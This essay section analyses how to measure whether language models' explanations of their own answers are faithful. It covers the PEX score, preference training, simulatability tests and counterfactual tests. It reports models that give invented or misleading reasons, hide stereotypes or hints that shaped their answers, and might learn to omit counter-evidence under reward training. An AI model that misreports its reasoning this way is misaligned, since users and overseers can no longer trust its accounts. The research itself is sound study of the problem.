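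A better defence of this premise starts from Zhao and Daumé's view that an explanation should specify the deductive or law-governed process behind a prediction. A complete account of how a model got from a review to "deceptive" could not also describe how it got from the same review to "truthful", because the same steps from the same starting point lead to the same answer. The premise is therefore true of complete accounts. But the explanations in the experiment usually give only two or three reasons, and even if those are true, they may omit the one that ruled out the alternative.

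The other premise depends on what "inconsistent" means. In their introduction, Zhao and Daumé describe an inconsistent explanation as one that supports both an answer and its negation. No explanation can do this under the PEX score, because the score is antisymmetric. An explanation can fit both answers and score about zero, or favour the alternative and score clearly below zero. Neither kind is evidence against the alternative, so the premise holds for both. It does not hold for an explanation that scores below zero only because the measurement is distorted, as some of Mistral's probably did.

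### A cause that fits both answers

A model can rely on a feature that favours neither answer on its own. Suppose a model follows the rule in this table, and the four kinds of review are equally common.

| | Vague review | Detailed review |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | Deceptive | Truthful |
| Negative review | Truthful | Deceptive |

The model reads a positive, vague review, answers "deceptive" and explains that the review uses a lot of positive language. The explanation gives a real cause of the answer, since the model would have answered "truthful" if the same vague review had been negative. But half of all positive reviews are "deceptive" under this rule. The weight of evidence is therefore zero, because a reader who knows the rule and learns only that the review is positive still has even odds between the two answers.

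Zhao and Daumé could reply that the explanation gives only part of the cause. Positive language led to "deceptive" only in combination with vagueness, and "the review is positive but vague" fits just one answer. This reply works if a faithful explanation has to be complete enough to support one answer over the other. But "unfaithful" then covers incomplete explanations as well as those that make something up. A user can ask for more detail if an explanation is incomplete but should distrust all of it if part is made up, and a score near zero does not distinguish the two.

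A guess raises a similar problem. If nothing in the review decided the model's answer, "this was a guess" is a faithful report but supports neither answer. It would be more honest than an invented reason with a high score, though one could object that it only admits there is nothing to explain.

### An explanation that admits counter-evidence

An honest explanation may mention reasons on both sides. Suppose a model starts at even odds and gives "no specific examples" a weight of 2.0 for "deceptive" and the name of a hotel employee a weight of −0.8. The total is 1.2, so the model answers "deceptive" with a probability of about 0.77. For a reader who hasn't seen the review, an explanation that mentions both features scores 1.2, while one that mentions only the missing examples scores 2.0.

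The honest explanation still supports the answer, because the reasons for the answer outweighed those against it. This counts in favour of the claim that a faithful explanation must support the answer. It also shows a danger in training on the score, since DPO would push the model towards the one-sided explanation and could teach it to leave out counter-evidence.

The defence fails when the model's answer depends on its starting odds. Suppose a model has learned that most reviews on a certain website are fake, so it starts with log-odds of 1.5 for "deceptive". The features of one review have a total weight of −0.5, which lowers the log-odds to 1.0. The model still answers "deceptive", but a faithful account of those features scores −0.5. Adding that most reviews on the site are fake would not raise the score for a reader who already knows this, so the complete explanation is faithful but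 still has a negative score.

This is unlikely to explain many of the negative scores in the PEX experiment, where the two answers were equally common. But even there, a fully honest explanation could score about zero if the model had already taken the explanation's reasons into account, and small errors could then make the score positive or negative.

A negative score is therefore evidence of unfaithfulness but doesn't prove it. The evidence is stronger when the explanation cites a feature as favouring the answer. For example, if the recommendation of another hotel moves Mistral's classifier towards "deceptive", the explanation that cited it as a reason for "truthful" is wrong about the direction of its effect, and the negative score reflects that error.

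### Support without a real cause

An explanation can also strongly favour the answer and still be unfaithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a moral dilemma in which a car can continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures.

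That principle clearly supports continuing straight over swerving. But when the genders were reversed, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men. The principle applied equally to both cases, so it does not explain the choices. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models (2026)* cites earlier experiments by Turpin and colleagues on BBQ, a test of social bias, in which models frequently justified answers based on stereotypes without mentioning the stereotype. *Faithful or Fabricated? (2026)* reviews later tests in which reasoning models seldom disclosed hints that had clearly influenced their answers. Mayne and colleagues argue that such tests are becoming less informative because newer models are less often misled by the hints, and a model that ignores a hint has no influence to disclose.

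Rewarding explanations for supporting the answer could make this problem worse. In the training method MARIO, an outside model judges whether an explanation logically supports the correct answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness (2026)* argues that this rewards persuasive justifications and may discourage a model from disclosing its biases.

The PEX score uses the classifier's own probabilities, so a reason that doesn't change them scores 0. But a reason can change them even if it played no part in the classifier's answer. Suppose a user suggests "deceptive" and the model agrees because of the suggestion. The explanation "I followed the user's suggestion" might leave the probability of "deceptive" at 0.8 and score 0, while an invented reason might raise it to 0.95 and score 1.56, in which case DPO would favour the invented reason.

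### Teaching a student to imitate the classifier

Zhao and Daumé acknowledge that training might make explanations more consistent without making them more faithful. To check, they used a 2022 test from Pruthi and colleagues, which assumes that a faithful explanation of a model's answers should help someone else learn to predict those answers.

1. The fine-tuned classifier acts as the teacher. The experimenters take 10 or 20 validation reviews, along with the teacher's answers and an explanation of each answer.
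2. The student is a copy of the original model without the fine-tuning on reviews. It learns to write the teacher's answer followed by the explanation.
3. The student classifies the test reviews without seeing any explanations.
4. The experimenters compare the student's answers with the teacher's, using the teacher's answers as the standard even when they are wrong.

Withholding the explanations at test time prevents label leakage. The training sets are small because a student with many examples can learn well from the answers alone. Each result is an average over five training passes.

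The table gives the students' F1 scores, averaged over training sets of 10 and 20. "Ordinary" explanations come from the fine-tuned classifier and "preference-trained" ones from the version trained with DPO.

| Teacher | Reviews | Labels only | Ordinary explanations | Preference-trained explanations | Gain over ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | TripAdvisor | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 | 3.6 |
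| Llama-2 | TripAdvisor | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 | 5.1 |
| Yi-1.5 | TripAdvisor | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 | 4.9 |
| Mistral | Amazon | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama-2 | Amazon | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 | 2.4 |
| Yi-1.5 | Amazon | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 | 9.7 |

Preference-trained explanations did best in every row. The largest gain was 9.7 points of F1 on a test of imitation, although the paper's abstract describes it as a 9.7% improvement in faithfulness. Ordinary explanations did not always help, and Llama-2's made its student slightly worse on hotel reviews.

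The hotel scores are also low. The paper does not specify whether F1 covers one answer or averages over both. If it covers one, a student that gave that answer to every review would score about 67, because about half of its predictions would be right and it would miss no reviews where that answer was correct. Only two of the nine hotel scores are higher.

The largest gain depends heavily on the smaller training set. The results are for Yi-1.5 on Amazon reviews, with 95% confidence intervals across the training passes.

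| Training examples | Labels only | Ordinary explanations | Preference-trained explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.8 ± 11.7 | 68.0 ± 11.8 | 81.9 ± 8.1 |
| 20 | 81.8 ± 1.8 | 82.9 ± 2.7 | 88.4 ± 3.1 |

With 10 examples, preference training adds 13.9 points, but the two intervals overlap. If the errors are independent, the difference is 13.9 ± 14.3 points, approximately, and that interval includes zero. With 20 examples, the difference is about 5.5 ± 4.1 points. This gain is closer to the gains for the hotel reviews and is probably a better guide. Zhao and Daumé used a paired significance test, which can detect smaller differences because the students in each comparison learned from the same reviews.

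### What the students may have learned

Better training text could produce these gains even if the explanations were no more faithful. The teachers classify about 93% of reviews correctly, so a student that gets better at spotting fake reviews will also agree with its teacher more often. An explanation that points out a reliable sign of a fake review can help the student spot them even if the teacher never used that sign.

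The most informative control would be to train students on explanations that a different model writes for the same answers. That model can describe signs of fake reviews but has no access to the teacher's decision process. If its explanations helped students as much as the teacher's did, the gain would not be evidence that preference-trained explanations reveal anything specific to the teacher.

Another check would look only at the reviews the teacher gets wrong. A student should reproduce some of these mistakes if it has learned about the teacher, but not if it has learned only the task. Each teacher would get only about 20 hotel reviews and 28 product reviews wrong, so the experimenter would have to pool the results.

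DPO leaves the classifier unchanged, so the students all have to predict the same answers, which makes the comparison fairer. DPO also cannot have made the classifier's decisions simpler or easier to explain, so any improvement must be in the descriptions.

After DPO, the explainer is a modified copy that comments on another model's decisions. It can still describe them accurately, as an outside observer might, but it was trained to write texts that raise the classifier's odds. A text can raise those odds without describing how the classifier reached its answer before it read the text.

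### Predicting answers to related questions

Researchers can test faithfulness only through proxy measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)* points out that these measures rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations help to predict its behaviour. They used seven datasets, on topics including heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and paired each question with a related one, based on a real case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. A second model saw both questions and the first model's answer to the original. It predicted the first model's answer to the related question, once without the explanation and once with it.

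Their measure, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation corrects 9 of a possible 30 points, so the normalised gain is 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. Some models answer the same question differently when asked again, which limits how well anyone can predict them. For Qwen3-32B, this limited the possible gain to 77.8%, and the actual gain was 35.6%.

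They also ran the control that the student-teacher test lacks, replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table gives the normalised gains for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanations | Another model's explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
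| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations did better than other models' explanations in every family, and none of the 95% confidence intervals for the differences includes zero. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that outsiders lack. But the other models' explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the gain. This may be partly because models that give the same answer often decide in similar ways. If the same is true of explanations of fake reviews, most of the students' improvement could also come from information another model could supply.

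A positive average can hide serious failures. For the ten models whose rates the paper lists, 5.8% to 15.1% of cases were "highly misleading", meaning the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

An explanation can do well on this test without supporting the answer. Under the rule in the table of positive and vague reviews, "a lot of positive language" gives no support for "deceptive" on its own, but it could still help a predictor guess that the model would change its answer if the review became negative.

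### Changing or keeping the cited factors

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested whether the factors in an explanation influenced the answer. Eight models did two tasks based on invented data. In one, they read a client profile with 18 features and chose one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, they rated the risk of a prompt with three or four risky elements, such as profanity or a request for illegal advice. Each task had 100 cases, and the models named the three factors that they said had most influenced each answer.

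The researchers gave every factor two scores. Its necessity score is how often the answer changed when they altered or removed only that factor. Its sufficiency score is how often the answer stayed the same when they kept that factor and hid or removed the others. They tried each change three times.

| | Choosing an advisor | Rating a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the model's ranking and necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
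| Correlation between the model's ranking and sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Answers with an uncited factor more necessary than a cited one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Answers with an uncited factor more sufficient than a cited one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The explanations contain some information about causes, but they often miss important ones. The high omission rates for advisors should be interpreted with some caution, because each profile has at least 15 uncited features, and any of them could matter more than the weakest cited one. By contrast, a prompt with three risky elements has none left to omit if the model cites all three.

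The two kinds of influence also differ. Within individual models, the necessity and sufficiency rankings of the cited factors had a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.35 in the advisor task. Under the rule about positive and vague reviews, for example, changing positive language to negative always changes the answer, so positive language is highly necessary. But positive language alone gives the model no basis for choosing an answer, so it is not sufficient.

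This study tests whether the stated reasons caused the answer more directly than the PEX score does. Its test would still give a lower score to an honest explanation that admitted counter-evidence, since removing a reason against an answer would usually leave the answer unchanged. Each explanation is also only three names from a fixed list, so the results may not apply to free-text explanations.

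*From Plausible to Actionable (2026)* questions whether tests that alter the input are suitable for models' explanations of themselves, because even removing a comma can unexpectedly change an answer. Hiding 17 of a client's 18 features is a much larger change. In the necessity test, Pawar and colleagues tried to limit this problem by replacing a feature's value with another realistic one instead of leaving it blank.

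### Writing new inputs from the explanation

Sufficiency can also be tested with free text. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, ask whether an explanation contains enough information to account for the model's output. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question about an input and explains its answer.
2. It reads the explanation and writes alternative inputs that could have the same explanation.
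3. It answers the question again for each alternative input.
4. The researchers compare these outputs with the original output.

If the explanation is "a lot of positive language", the model might write ten positive reviews and call five of them deceptive. The explanation would then be insufficient, because reviews that fit it get both answers. Of the three 2026 studies, this one comes closest to testing support. It also avoids the problem of explaining what the model has already read, because the model judges new reviews rather than the original one.

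The result depends on which alternative inputs the model writes. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if a model's output varies among inputs with the same explanation, the explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another. In the earlier example, a model answers "deceptive" because of the word "Chicago" but cites a lack of specific examples. If all the alternative reviews are vague and mention Chicago, the model will call every one deceptive and the explanation will look sufficient. But the answers will vary if some of the vague reviews are about hotels in other cities, which will show that the explanation omits a cause.

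The method lets the model choose the alternatives so that they reflect its own beliefs about which inputs are possible. The researchers found that explanations were generally insufficient even in this setting, which they call favourable. Sufficiency was only weakly correlated with the model's size, its accuracy or the uncertainty of its output. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations became steadily more useful with size in the Qwen 3 family, but found no clear trend among the proprietary models.

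The two studies' main findings are compatible, although one is positive about explanations and the other is negative. Explanations can correct a third of a predictor's mistakes and still leave out much of what determined the answers.
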